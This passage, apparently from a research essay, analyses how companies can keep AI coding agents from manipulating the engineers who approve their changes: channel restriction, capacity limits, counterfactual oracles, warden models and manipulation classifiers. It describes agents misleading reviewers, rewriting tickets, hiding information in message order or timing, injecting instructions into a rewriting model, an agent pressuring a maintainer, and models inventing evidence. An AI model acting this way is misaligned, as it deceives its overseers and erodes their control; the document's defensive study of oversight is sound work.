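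In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) observed what happened when brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks about the sellers' accounts. After an account with a complaint against it went out of use, the next purchase went through a different bank in 69% of cases and failed in 21%, compared with 45% and 18% for accounts that disappeared without a complaint. So the complaints mainly forced sellers to change banks, which could cost them more than $1 million in funds held back by the old bank.

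Sellers of counterfeit software suffered most, and many shut down, because each new account they opened drew more complaints. The pharmacies adapted by disguising their payments as sales of groceries or cosmetics, or by demanding photo ID to keep out investigators. The ID rule drove away real customers too, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of its orders went through.

None of this ended spam, which still made up 45% of the world's email in 2025, according to Kaspersky (2026). The sender's profit is also a poor measure of the harm. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, roughly 100 times the $200 million or so that spammers and their merchants earned from it worldwide.

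#### Does a model pay anything?

An AI model has no comparable expense. The company pays for the computing, and a misleading description costs about as much to produce as an accurate one. The model also doesn't need millions of readers, because each description goes to someone who has to make a decision. Approving a change costs that person nothing at the time, so it is more like opening a free electronic postcard than buying from a pharmacy. In the Storm study, emails about such a postcard got people to run a program 47 times as often, per email, as the pharmacy emails got them to buy.

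Developers can discourage manipulation by penalising it during training, but they can penalise only what they detect, which may teach the model to be subtler. A limit on attempts doesn't have this weakness. If each attempt to get a faulty change approved had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 64% with 20 attempts and 14% with three. Real attempts aren't independent, since a reviewer may remember the last one or get tired of refusing. But the limit works however well the agent writes, which also favours restricting channels.

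The approval itself is the closest equivalent to the spammers' banks. An agent can change its wording as easily as a spammer replaces a domain, but it can't merge a change without an authorised person's approval. The company decides who can approve and how much one approval allows, and it can require a second approval for changes that are hard to undo.

### Messages the overseer needs

Blocking email does little harm because people want so little of what gets blocked. If providers had refused all 82.7 million pharmacy emails that reached a mail server, 28 people would have missed a purchase. Similarly, Vanderose found that open-source maintainers rarely merged pull requests they considered slop, typically closed them within three days, and mostly gave no reason.

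An overseer can't treat the agent's reports this way. The company wants the agent's work, and someone has to understand that work well enough to approve it. If the company blocks the agent's description of the work, the engineer has to reconstruct the information from the code, get it elsewhere, or decide without it.

By the standards of spam filtering, a ban on free-text descriptions would have a very high false positive rate. In Gong and colleagues' sample, it would have removed about 56 acceptable descriptions for each one that badly mismatched the code. A mismatch isn't the same as manipulation, and some acceptable descriptions are of little use to anyone, but email users wouldn't accept a filter that discarded 56 real messages for every piece of spam.

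The lost messages could include the most important ones. While fixing a bug, an agent might notice that the tests pass only because the test database is empty, or that the change will delete customer records in an unusual case. A designer can add a box to the form for each danger they foresee, but the agent needs free text to warn of any other. A person whose email is blocked can usually telephone, but an agent has no such fallback if the company has deliberately closed its other channels, so nobody may ever discover that a warning was lost.

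This is the most serious objection to channel restriction that comes from the comparison with email. The success of port blocking and blocklists doesn't answer it, because they mostly stopped mail that recipients were better off without. The objection is weaker for facts that the engineer can get from a test system, and for small changes that are easy to read. Needing to read the agent's messages also exposes the engineer to any persuasion in them. But when a change is large and unfamiliar, the objection favours letting the explanation through and judging its content, even though the other differences from email mostly favour restriction.

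### Which lessons carry over

The clearest lesson from email is that a detector's accuracy on ordinary messages doesn't predict its accuracy against a sender that adapts. This lesson applies at least as much to AI models, so a designer should test a classifier against a model that gets repeated chances to beat it.

The contrast between port blocking and the McColo shutdown also applies to an AI model and its overseer. A rule that covers a whole path lasts longer than a block on one source, provided the sender has no other path. As in email, signatures have limited value, because they can prove where a test result came from but not that the agent's interpretation of it is right.

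Email's very high block rates don't carry over to an AI model and its overseer, because they depend on bulk campaigns and a constant supply of reports. Graham's hope that filters would make spam too bland to sell anything doesn't carry over either, because engineers expect a description of a change to be dull and technical. A dull sentence that leaves out one important condition can be enough to get a bad change approved.

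## Restricting the channels and message types a model may use

Proposals to make an AI system safe by limiting what it can say are older than today's language models. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, traces them to early work such as *Thinking Inside the Box* by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), on systems that can only answer questions. It was clear even then that because people act on the answers, a system that can charm, bribe or blackmail them isn't really confined. A coding agent does much more than answer questions, but it still needs an engineer's approval to merge a change, and a designer can put similar limits on everything that reaches the engineer.

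### Listing the channels and closing most of them

The designer starts by listing every path from the agent to the engineer, including paths that nobody set up for communication:

| Channel | How it reaches the engineer | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | The agent answers questions or starts a conversation | Closed during review |
| Change description | The engineer reads it before the code | A short form |
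| Code comments | They sit beside the code under review | Hidden until the engineer has recorded a first view |
| File names | A new file's name can include "security_approved" | Only names that fit the project's naming rules |
| Logs | The agent's program prints messages next to the test results | Only the test system's own results |
| Tickets | The engineer compares the change with the task in the ticket | Read-only for the agent |
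| Email | Automatic notifications quote the agent's text | A fixed sentence with a link |
| Other agents | A second agent repeats the first one's claims in a summary | The same limits for every agent |
| Third parties | An outsider passes on the agent's request | No outgoing messages, and access only to listed websites |

A designer listing the channels through which an agent can reach an engineer can easily overlook tickets and notifications. An agent that can edit a ticket can rewrite the task to match what it did, and the engineer will then compare the change with the altered task. To check the list, the designer can have the agent write a unique nonsense word everywhere it can write, then search the engineer's screens, inbox and chat for that word and count every place it appears as a channel.

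The designer then closes each channel the engineer doesn't need for the decision and blocks any new one by default. The closed channels include those to people outside the company. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to pressure one such person, a software maintainer, in July 2026.

The agent still has to be able to send the engineer code. A formatting tool can take away the agent's choice of layout, but the agent also chooses the names of functions and variables, and the engineer needs those names to understand the program.

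### Limiting what the agent learns about the engineer

Information also flows from reviewers to the agent, which can tailor its messages if it knows who is reviewing the change, what that person approved before, and which messages preceded an approval.

Knowing what worked before seems to help a persuader most. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much each reply would change someone's belief. The persuading AI then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made openly available models 2.32 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. Using personal details about the listener added only 0.43 points.

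For models that leading developers had already trained heavily, choosing the best reply added only 0.63 points, possibly because their drafts were too similar. Hiding past results from a leading model may therefore achieve little, at least if the model learns only from other people's conversations.

An average can also hide a serious problem for a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the equivalent of one person in a team of 50 engineers, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

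The company can replace the engineer's name with "reviewer" and remove the names of approvers from the project history the agent sees. The agent needs to know what to fix, so the company can pass on a request such as "handle an empty list" without the rest of the discussion. The company should also keep approvals out of the model's training rewards, since training on approvals would teach the model which messages win approval even if the agent never saw a decision while working.

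Some information will still get through. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an agent that received one score per round from an evaluator it couldn't inspect. The researchers hid a marker string on the evaluator's side, scanned the agent's output for it in every round, and found no sign that the agent had copied protected material. But they acknowledge that over a very long run, an agent could work out from the scores alone how the evaluator weighs different features. Approval or rejection conveys less than a score, but Lowd and Meek's spammer needed only to know whether each test message arrived. Reporting decisions in batches would slow this kind of learning but not prevent it.

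### Labelling and signing messages

The review system should label each message with the model that wrote it and sign the label, so that the agent can't pose as a colleague. The agent must not have access to the signing key. It also needs its own account, because an agent that works under an engineer's login can send messages that look like the engineer's and carry a valid signature.

The signature should cover the message's text, recipient and time, and the exact version of the change. Otherwise the agent could copy a genuine "all tests passed" message from one change to another, much as spammers replay signed emails.

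Labels prevent impersonation but may do little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved participants' views by 9.74 points on average. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an AI or to a person, and 94.6% of them believed it. The labels had no significant effect on how far participants' views moved or how accurate they thought the message was.

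Other results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written, as well as research that found little difference. People may rate an argument as weaker but still change their views just as much, which would explain part of the disagreement. For an engineer, the label matters mostly when they might otherwise give the agent's messages the authority of a colleague's.

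### Choosing message types by counting them

The designer next decides what the agent may send through the channels that remain open. Channel capacity gives a simple way to compare the options:

C = log₂ N

N is the number of different messages a channel permits, and C is its capacity in bits. A channel that permits only a yes-or-no answer has N = 2 and C = 1.

Suppose the agent fills in a form instead of writing a description. It chooses one of 3 verdicts ("safe to merge", "needs work" or "unsure"), one of 5 severity levels, the file out of 200 that most needs attention, and one of 32 reason codes, such as "changes stored data". The form allows 3 × 5 × 200 × 32 = 96,000 different messages, so its capacity is about 16.6 bits.

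A page of English carries far more information than one of the forms. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter to measure how predictable English is. When they knew the previous 100 letters, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Predictable letters carry little information, and Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter. At that rate, a 500-word page of roughly 3,000 characters carries about 3,000 bits, as much as 180 of the forms.

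Estimates made with language models are similar. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) measured how well a model predicts the next token, a piece of text three or four characters long, and found about 3.7 bits per token, or 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

The 3,000-bit figure covers only pages that read like ordinary English. A text box that accepts any sequence of letters and spaces can carry about 4.76 bits per character, or more than 14,000 bits per page. The difference matters if a model could find strings that look like nonsense but still affect a reader.

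A form can also have more capacity than its designer intended. If the agent may list ten files in any order, its choice among the 3,628,800 possible orders adds nearly 22 bits, which more than doubles the form's capacity. Software can remove this freedom by sorting the files alphabetically. The submission time can also carry information, unless the system releases all forms on a fixed schedule.

### How much a model gains by choosing its message

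Capacity also limits how much a model can gain by choosing the best message. Suppose an engineer reviews a faulty change along with one permitted message drawn at random. Let p be the probability that the message causes a wrong approval, meaning the engineer approves the change but would have rejected it without the message.

Some messages are more dangerous than others. If q₁ is the probability that the first message causes a wrong approval, q₂ the probability for the second, and so on, then p is their average:

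p = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) / N

The probabilities therefore add up to Np. None of them can be negative, so none can be larger than their sum:

highest q ≤ Np

This limit applies however persuasive the model is. A more capable model is better at finding the most dangerous message on the list, but the limit already covers that message. If the most dangerous message varies between engineers or changes, the limit still holds on average, as long as p is an average over the same engineers and changes.

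If p is one in a million, the limits are as follows:

| What the agent may send | Number of messages | Capacity | Highest possible chance of a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit | 0.0002% |
| The form, with the files grouped into 20 folders | 9,600 | 13.2 bits | 0.96% |
| The full form | 96,000 | 16.6 bits | 9.6% |
| Any 20-bit message | 1,048,576 | 20 bits | No useful limit |
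| A page of ordinary English | About 2³⁰⁰⁰ | 3,000 bits | No useful limit |

At 20 bits, the upper bound Np is slightly more than one, which gives no information because no probability can exceed one. A designer who wants the chance to be below 1% can permit no more than 10,000 messages. Grouping the 200 files into 20 folders brings the number of messages within this limit, but the engineer then has to find the right file in the folder.

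The true chance is probably well below the 9.6% limit, which it would reach only if one of the 96,000 messages caused all the wrong approvals.

### Where the calculation stops helping

A company has to measure p, the chance of a wrong approval in one trial, and very small values are almost impossible to measure. If it runs n trials without a wrong approval, it can be about 95% confident that p is below 3/n. To show that p is below one in a million, it would need three million trials without a wrong approval, which would take about 240 years at 50 reviews per working day.

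A more realistic 3,000 trials without a wrong approval would show that p is below one in 1,000. The company could then permit only ten messages if it wanted to keep the model's chance of getting a wrong approval below 1%. Simulated reviewers could complete millions of trials, but the messages that fool them may not be the ones that fool people.

A p of one in a million is also far too low for the form in this example, because a third of all random forms carry the verdict "safe to merge". If that verdict caused a wrong approval in just one case in 1,000, p would be at least one in 3,000, and Np would be 32. The calculation is therefore useful for rare messages that work unusually well on a particular reader, but it gives little assurance against an ordinary false verdict.

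Short lists also help against ordinary false answers, because the company can test every option. With three verdicts, it can show each one to a sample of engineers alongside faulty changes and measure how often they approve. This directly estimates the approval rate for the most dangerous verdict, so the formula is unnecessary. Testing all 96,000 combinations would be impractical.

Even a single bit can do serious harm. If the form asks whether a change deletes customer records and the agent falsely answers "no", the engineer may approve the change for that reason alone. Capacity measures how many messages a model can choose from, not how much the reader relies on the answer. For a question this important, the company should use a test or a second reviewer instead of the agent's answer.

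The agent also chooses the code, so a value of p measured on random bugs may be too low for faults that the agent has made hard to spot, like those in the programs that students accepted in Wen and colleagues' study. The trials should therefore use faulty changes that a model has written to get past a reviewer.

### Messages that add up

Each additional message lets the model convey more information. Two forms allow 96,000², or about 9.2 billion, combinations and together carry 33 bits. If the engineer remembers the first form while reading the second, the limit for one form does not cover the combined effect of both.

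Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example with two low-bandwidth Oracles, systems that can choose only from a list of safe answers. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and the other for the second half. Each half would be safe, but together they could form a dangerous message. The two Oracles would have a reason to cooperate if neither received its reward until both had answered.

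Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the designers to check and reward each answer before they ask for the next one. The system must also maximize only the reward for its current answer, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers. Designers can meet the first condition for a coding agent when a test settles the question within minutes, but not when the question is whether the code will be easy to maintain next year.

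Influence can build up even if the messages never combine into anything dangerous. Oberman models a person who follows an adviser's recommendation in a share ε of decisions and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each message, the share becomes:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. A message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway, so checking whether each message changes a decision won't detect that reliance.

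Oberman's adviser earns approval, and people who rely on it approve more. In his numerical example, a message that builds reliance earns 0.1 points less approval than the most helpful answer, but closes 1% of the gap between current and complete reliance. Each 10 percentage points of reliance adds 0.1 points to approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and the adviser values approval in the next round at 95% of approval now. On these numbers, an adviser that starts from zero does best by using its first 64 messages to build reliance, until the person follows about 47% of its recommendations. After that, it gives the most helpful answers.

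If something reset the person's reliance to zero after every 15 messages, the adviser would never gain by building it, but with a reset after every 16 messages it would. The exact threshold means little for a real team, since it depends on invented numbers and a deliberately simple model in which people never use advice to form their own plans. But the example shows that the length of a working relationship can change what an adviser gains by building reliance, even when the reward stays the same.

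A company could instead set a fixed ceiling on ε by hiding the agent's verdict on a random half of the changes, so that the engineer couldn't follow it more than half the time. The ceiling limits how much control the engineer can lose, but the agent may still gain by building reliance up to that limit. Short sessions remove the incentive to build reliance but don't limit how much a model could build within one session. Neither measure undoes changes the engineer has already approved.

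The reset in Oberman's model applies to the person's reliance, so clearing the agent's memory doesn't count as one. An engineer who has stopped checking the agent's work won't start again just because its memory was cleared. Assigning a different engineer would come closer, although that person may have the same habit from working with the same model.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, leaves the channel wide and removes the reward for influencing the reader. Applied to code review, it might ask a model how many tests in a separate collection a change will fail. In a random 1% of cases, the engineer never sees the prediction. The test system runs the tests and gives the model this reward:

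R = −(F − o)²

F is the actual number of failures and o is the model's prediction. In the other 99% of cases, the model receives no reward and the engineer reads the prediction. The model can't distinguish the two cases in advance, so it does best by always predicting the expected number of failures if nobody reads the answer.

Basing rewards on the predictions that people read would penalize warnings that work. If the model predicts seven failures and the engineer fixes the code, the tests pass and the prediction looks wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A model that is free to choose its wording may instead give an answer that makes itself come true. The paper also proposes a version in which the unread answers exist only in the model's planning, so the company doesn't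 have to withhold any real ones.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the outcome. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from unread predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published predictions remained inaccurate because they described what would have happened if nobody had read them. Such predictions are still useful as warnings about code, because an engineer needs to know what the current version would do if nobody read the warning.

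*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion about incentives by mapping what affects the reward. The reward does not depend on what happens after someone reads the answer, so the model has no incentive to influence those events.

However, this design works only if an automatic system can score the question, which excludes ones like "Is this a good way to organise the code?" The model must also have no other incentive to win approval. An agent rewarded for merged changes still benefits from a misleading prediction, so a separate model that gains nothing from a merge should make the predictions.

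Restricting a model to a short list of answers can still work for some questions that can't be scored automatically. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking an Oracle which research project to fund, funding a random project as well, and rewarding the Oracle according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one. In code review, the model could name the file most likely to contain a serious fault. An engineer would inspect that file and a random one without knowing which the model had chosen, and the model's reward would depend on the difference between what the engineer found in each. This takes extra review time, but the company also learns whether the model's suggestions are better than chance.

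### Limits on length, rate and replies

Many teams will want to keep some free text. The selection limit can't help them, because 20 bits is only about four words of ordinary English, so the case for limiting the length of an explanation depends on experiments.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no such effect from explanations in general. People who saw one of two kinds of explanation were about as confident in their decisions as people who saw none (averages between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7), and they reported relying on the AI about as much. The results are compatible because the first comparison varied the length of explanations and the second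 varied their type or presence. Together, they support cutting long explanations more than banning short ones.

A limit on the number of claims may be better than a limit on words. In Hackenburg and Tappin's experiments, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. A form that allows three claims, each linked to the relevant lines of code, would also give the engineer a manageable number to check. Preferring a limit on claims is a guess based on political conversations, and a model could still choose three true claims that support only one side.

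There is little direct evidence on rate limits. The experiment in which shorter, slower replies removed about 30% of an AI's effect can't separate the effect of speed from that of length. A rate limit does restrict how many times an agent can resubmit a rejected change, and it also limits the total information the agent can send. Fifty forms a day carry about 830 bits, roughly the information in a little more than a quarter of a page of text.

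The evidence is better for stopping the agent from replying, since a single message was only about two-thirds as persuasive as a conversation in Hackenburg and Tappin's study. But an engineer who can't ask questions may misunderstand the change. One compromise is to let the engineer choose from a fixed list of questions and have the agent answer through the form, with an exception for urgent warnings.

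### Rewriting by a second model

The company can have a second model rewrite every message from the agent, regardless of its content, before the engineer reads it. Rewriting can remove flattery, false urgency and wording chosen for a particular reader. It also makes it harder for the agent to learn which phrases persuade the engineer, because the engineer never sees the original wording.

No one seems to have published an experiment on whether rewriting a model's messages protects someone who has to approve its work, and there is some reason to expect a small effect. Hackenburg and Tappin found that instructing models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values, or to begin by listening to their views, made them less persuasive. If facts account for most of the persuasion, a faithful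 rewrite will preserve most of it, because it keeps the same facts even when the selection is one-sided.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. The second model might leave out the one condition under which the code fails, and a similar omission misled Kaufman and Murali's programmers. The agent could also plant instructions for the second model in the text it writes. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* lists this as a risk for any model that judges files an agent has written, although the researchers didn't observe it.

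A stricter version has the second model read the explanation and fill in the form, which allows 96,000 possible messages. The agent can still mislead the second model, but its explanation can affect the engineer only through which message the second model chooses. The engineer loses the explanation, so this version suits routine changes better than large, unfamiliar ones. A company can test either version by giving two similar groups of engineers the same faulty changes, one group with the agent's original text and the other with the second model's output, and comparing how many changes each group approves. The test should also include sound changes, because output that made engineers reject everything would look like a success on the faulty ones.

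## Detecting manipulation in what a model writes

A company that lets an agent's explanations reach human overseers has to decide whether each one is manipulative. To train or test a program for this, the company needs examples that people have already labelled. If those people disagree about what counts as manipulation, the program's scores are a poor measure of how well it detects manipulation.

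### What annotators can agree on

In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had language models write conversations in which a chatbot advises someone on a purchase, a personal decision or a political question. The researchers told the chatbot to use one of seven manipulative tactics, to be persuasive, or simply to be helpful. Seven annotators who had passed a test on the definitions then rated how far they agreed that "the AI agent was being manipulative", and did the same for each tactic.

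Annotators found manipulation in 84% of the conversations where the chatbot was instructed to manipulate, 75% of those where it was instructed only to persuade, and 10% of the helpful ones. The ratings can't show whether the models manipulate when asked to persuade or whether people see manipulation in most determined persuasion.

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On the general question, Contro and colleagues' annotators scored 0.61, or 0.80 on a measure less distorted by lopsided data. On the first measure, agreement on individual tactics ranged from 0.59 for peer pressure to 0.17 for "negging" (making people feel bad about themselves so that they comply). *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports a score of 0.43 for five college students who answered yes or no to whether a dialogue contained any mental manipulation.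 The students found shaming and anger fairly easy to label, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. Playing down a side effect of its code, as an AI agent might, is probably closer to denial than to anger.

Raters agree much more when the categories are narrow. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), raters looked only at companion chatbots' replies to a user saying goodbye, and sorted the manipulative ones into six types, such as pressuring the user to respond. Their agreement was between 0.91 and 1.00 for every app. A company could write similarly narrow definitions for code review, such as "reports an approval that the review platform didn't record". The labels would be reliable, but they would cover only the tricks somebody had already thought of.

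Some datasets also leave out the hard cases. *CLAIM* (2025), which covers courtroom dialogue, describes manipulation as inherently subjective, and its researchers tried to keep only examples on which most annotators agreed. For *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025), the researchers hired only annotators who matched at least 85% of an earlier dataset's labels in a qualifying test. Both choices make sense for training a classifier, but they make the resulting test sets easier than real traffic, which includes ambiguous messages.

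### Definitions in law and in developers' tests

The EU's AI Act defines forbidden manipulation mainly by its results. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 bans AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

Google DeepMind, where Akbulut and colleagues work, also counts attempts. In its tests of Gemini 3 Pro, a response counts as manipulative if it contains at least one of eight cues:

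- an appeal to guilt
- an appeal to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- a false promise
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second AI model checks responses for manipulative cues. In conversations about public policy, it found them in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had a hidden goal but no such instructions.

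Some of these cues may not persuade people. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes in belief, while maligning others and making people doubt their surroundings were correlated with larger ones. These correlations are exploratory and don't show what caused the changes, but a classifier that gives every cue the same weight could flag many messages that put people off instead of persuading them.

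Google DeepMind also measures results by comparing people who talked to the model with people who read information cards. A developer can use such a comparison to set a threshold for when a model as a whole needs more safeguards. But the comparison averages over thousands of people, so a company can't use it to decide which individual messages to stop.

Neither definition suits an overseer well. If an agent falsely writes that all tests passed, then at least on a plain reading, the message contains none of the eight cues. The law's definition depends on harm that nobody can see when the message arrives. A company would do better to define manipulation in terms of its own work and to check as many of the agent's claims as it can against its records, which doesn't require a classifier.

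### How current classifiers score

Contro and colleagues tested several large language models and three smaller ones that they had trained on their own data. The best average F1 score across all the labels was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.91 on the more general question of whether a conversation was manipulative.

Gemini's F1 score of 0.91 is only modestly above the 0.80 that a program would get by flagging every conversation, since the annotators' percentages imply that about two-thirds of the conversations were manipulative. The best of the small models scored 0.81. Gemini caught 96% of the manipulative conversations, but its precision of 87% implies that it also flagged roughly 30% of the harmless ones. Contro and colleagues warn that false positives would probably outnumber correct flags in a large volume of real conversations.

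Subtler manipulation is even harder to detect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built an agent that pursues a hidden aim, and two of them labelled 100 of its replies. Their agreement with each other ranged from 0.35 to 0.49. They also tried a language model as a classifier, but its agreement with them ranged from 0.01 to 0.11, barely better than chance, and they gave up on it.

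### A second model that warns the reader

A classifier can give advice instead of blocking messages. *LLM Wardens* reports the most complete test of this approach. After each message from the first AI, a second AI, the warden, either stays silent or sends two or three sentences that give a risk level, explain the concern and suggest one concrete action. The warden can't block messages or see the first AI's private reasoning.

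The researchers recruited 120 people, who each made four decisions after discussing them with an AI. The AI was an adversary with a hidden goal in two of the decisions, chosen at random, and an honest assistant in the other two. Some participants had a warden throughout, and others never did. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Without a warden, the adversary got its way 65.4% of the time. With one, it succeeded 30.4% of the time. The effect varied between decisions:

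| Decision | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success (points) | What the warden did when the AI was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | A worse fund with a high broker's fee | 45 | Encouraged some people to worry too much about the worst case |
| File access | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 | Led people to offer narrower access |
| Board pitch | A riskier strategy | 38 | Moved people towards the better option |
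| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 | Mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |

The fall for the hiring decision could have been due to chance. The file access decision is the closest to an overseer's work, because a coding agent asks for permission and the person grants or refuses it.

When the AI was honest, though, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden than without one. Whether the protection is worth this depends on how common adversaries are. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when at least about 20% of conversations are adversarial (8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6)). In the experiment, half of them were. If only one conversation in 1,000 is adversarial, the warden is worth using only if a successful manipulation is at least about 245 times as bad as losing a good decision. That could easily be true of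 an approval that exposes customer records, but not of most routine changes. The estimate is rough, partly because granting narrower file access counted as a loss even though it may have been sensible.

#### Weaker wardens

The researchers also ran thousands of simulations in which a language model took the person's place, across 14 decisions and seven model families. Without a warden, adversaries succeeded in 34.7% of conversations. The adversary was always the strongest of three models in its family, and the researchers tested each of the three as the warden. The success rate fell to 13.5% with the weakest warden, 12.8% with the middle one, and 10.8% with a warden as capable as the adversary.

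This is encouraging for anyone who expects to oversee models more capable than the ones they trust. Noticing pressure in a conversation may be easier than applying it skilfully. But the simulated people followed the warden's advice far more closely than real people did, so the numbers are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how well a human would resist. Honest assistants' success also fell by 14.8 points, a larger drop than with real people.

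The warden's explanation seems to help. In another set of simulations, the adversaries' success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could send only a fixed notice of risk. The researchers haven't yet repeated this comparison with people.

### Warnings that work without being noticed

*AI Watchdog* describes an experiment with a simpler warning, in which 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies followed instructions to manipulate, for example by flattering the user or by describing one hotel warmly and its rival in a single flat sentence. Participants could click a flag on any message that seemed manipulative.

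Across the five groups, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative turns, and the median number flagged was zero in every group. Flattery was especially hard to spot. Participants flagged 4% of it but went along with 77% of the suggestions that came with it.

One group received live warnings that they could dismiss. When a classifier detected a manipulative pattern, a cartoon dog barked, named the pattern and asked a question about the exchange. This group followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% in a group with no protection, and 13% of them chose the hotel that was both more expensive and lower rated, compared with 50% of the unprotected group. Yet they didn't flag more messages than the unprotected group or report more manipulation afterwards. An overseer may therefore benefit from a warning without being able to say what was wrong with the message.

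A more demanding warning, which required a written reply before people could continue, did not do better. The group that received it followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups. Two groups that learned about the patterns beforehand followed about 60%, but this improvement was also not statistically significant. With 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

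The classifier made frequent mistakes. The researchers had picked it from nine candidates because it agreed with the script on 92% of test messages, but its agreement fell to about 80% during the experiment. In the group with dismissable warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations and gave 4.1 warnings on the other 18 messages. Some of these may not have been real errors, because the chatbot didn't always follow the script. Still, people saw about one warning on those other messages for every two on scripted manipulations. The compliance measure covered only manipulative suggestions, so it can't show whether the warnings also put people off good ones.

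### What perfect labels can achieve

Smith and colleagues' system, DISARM, avoids the classifier's mistakes by getting its labels from the manipulative agent itself. Before each reply, the agent writes a plan that names the tactic and the hidden incentive it will use, and the interface shows both to the user.

In their experiment, 488 people asked this agent for advice on a topic such as managing money, while it tried to lead them towards a harmful belief. After its third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw a small tag under each manipulative reply that named the kind of pressure. They could click the tag to see the exact phrase highlighted, how the tactic might be working on them, and the incentive behind it.

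The unprotected group moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale. The group with labels moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Participants who saw labels also trusted the agent less and considered its advice more biased. But they simply carried on with the conversation in 40.5% of their messages, and challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5%.

This result is best read as an estimate of what very good labels could do. No company can expect a manipulative model to disclose its tactics, and the classifier that Smith and colleagues tried first was nearly useless. Every participant talked to a manipulative agent, so the study did not measure the harm false alarms would do. It also tested the tags and explanations together with a general notice that the chatbot may be manipulative, and that notice might account for much of the effect.

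### None of the adversaries was trying to evade detection

In the instructions printed in *LLM Wardens*, the adversary's task is to persuade the other party, keep its messages short and sound natural. The instructions don't mention the warden. The study used ready-made models and reports no training against the warden. The adversary could see the person's replies, which might hint at the advice they were getting, but nothing prompted it to look for such hints.

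The other two studies were even easier for the defence. The chatbot in *AI Watchdog* manipulated people at fixed points in a script, whatever the classifier did. Smith and colleagues' agent supplied its own labels, had to drop any tactic after three uses, and backed off when someone resisted. These results therefore show how well detection works against manipulators that aren't adapting to it, and email filters did much worse once spammers had adapted.

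### Requiring accuracy

A company can require the model to be accurate instead of looking for manipulation. In one of their experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model raised people's belief in a conspiracy by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale without this instruction and by 4.6 points with it. Its ability to argue people out of a conspiracy hardly changed, at 12.9 points without the instruction and 11.0 with it. These comparisons are between separate experiments, but both used the same model and procedure, and the difference in how much the model raised belief is large.

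Part of the improvement came from the model not promoting the conspiracy theory in about 15% of the conversations where it had to, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of its earlier effect. The share of its claims that were clearly false had fallen from 22.8% to 5.9%, so most of its ability to mislead evidently didn't depend on false claims.

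Some models already behave as if they had such a rule. Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 promoted the conspiracy in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and on average it reduced people's belief. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted it in 88% to 97%, and between 41% and 89% of the claims they made for it were false. Developers therefore seem able to build in such a rule, but a company can't assume that its model has it.

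#### True claims that mislead

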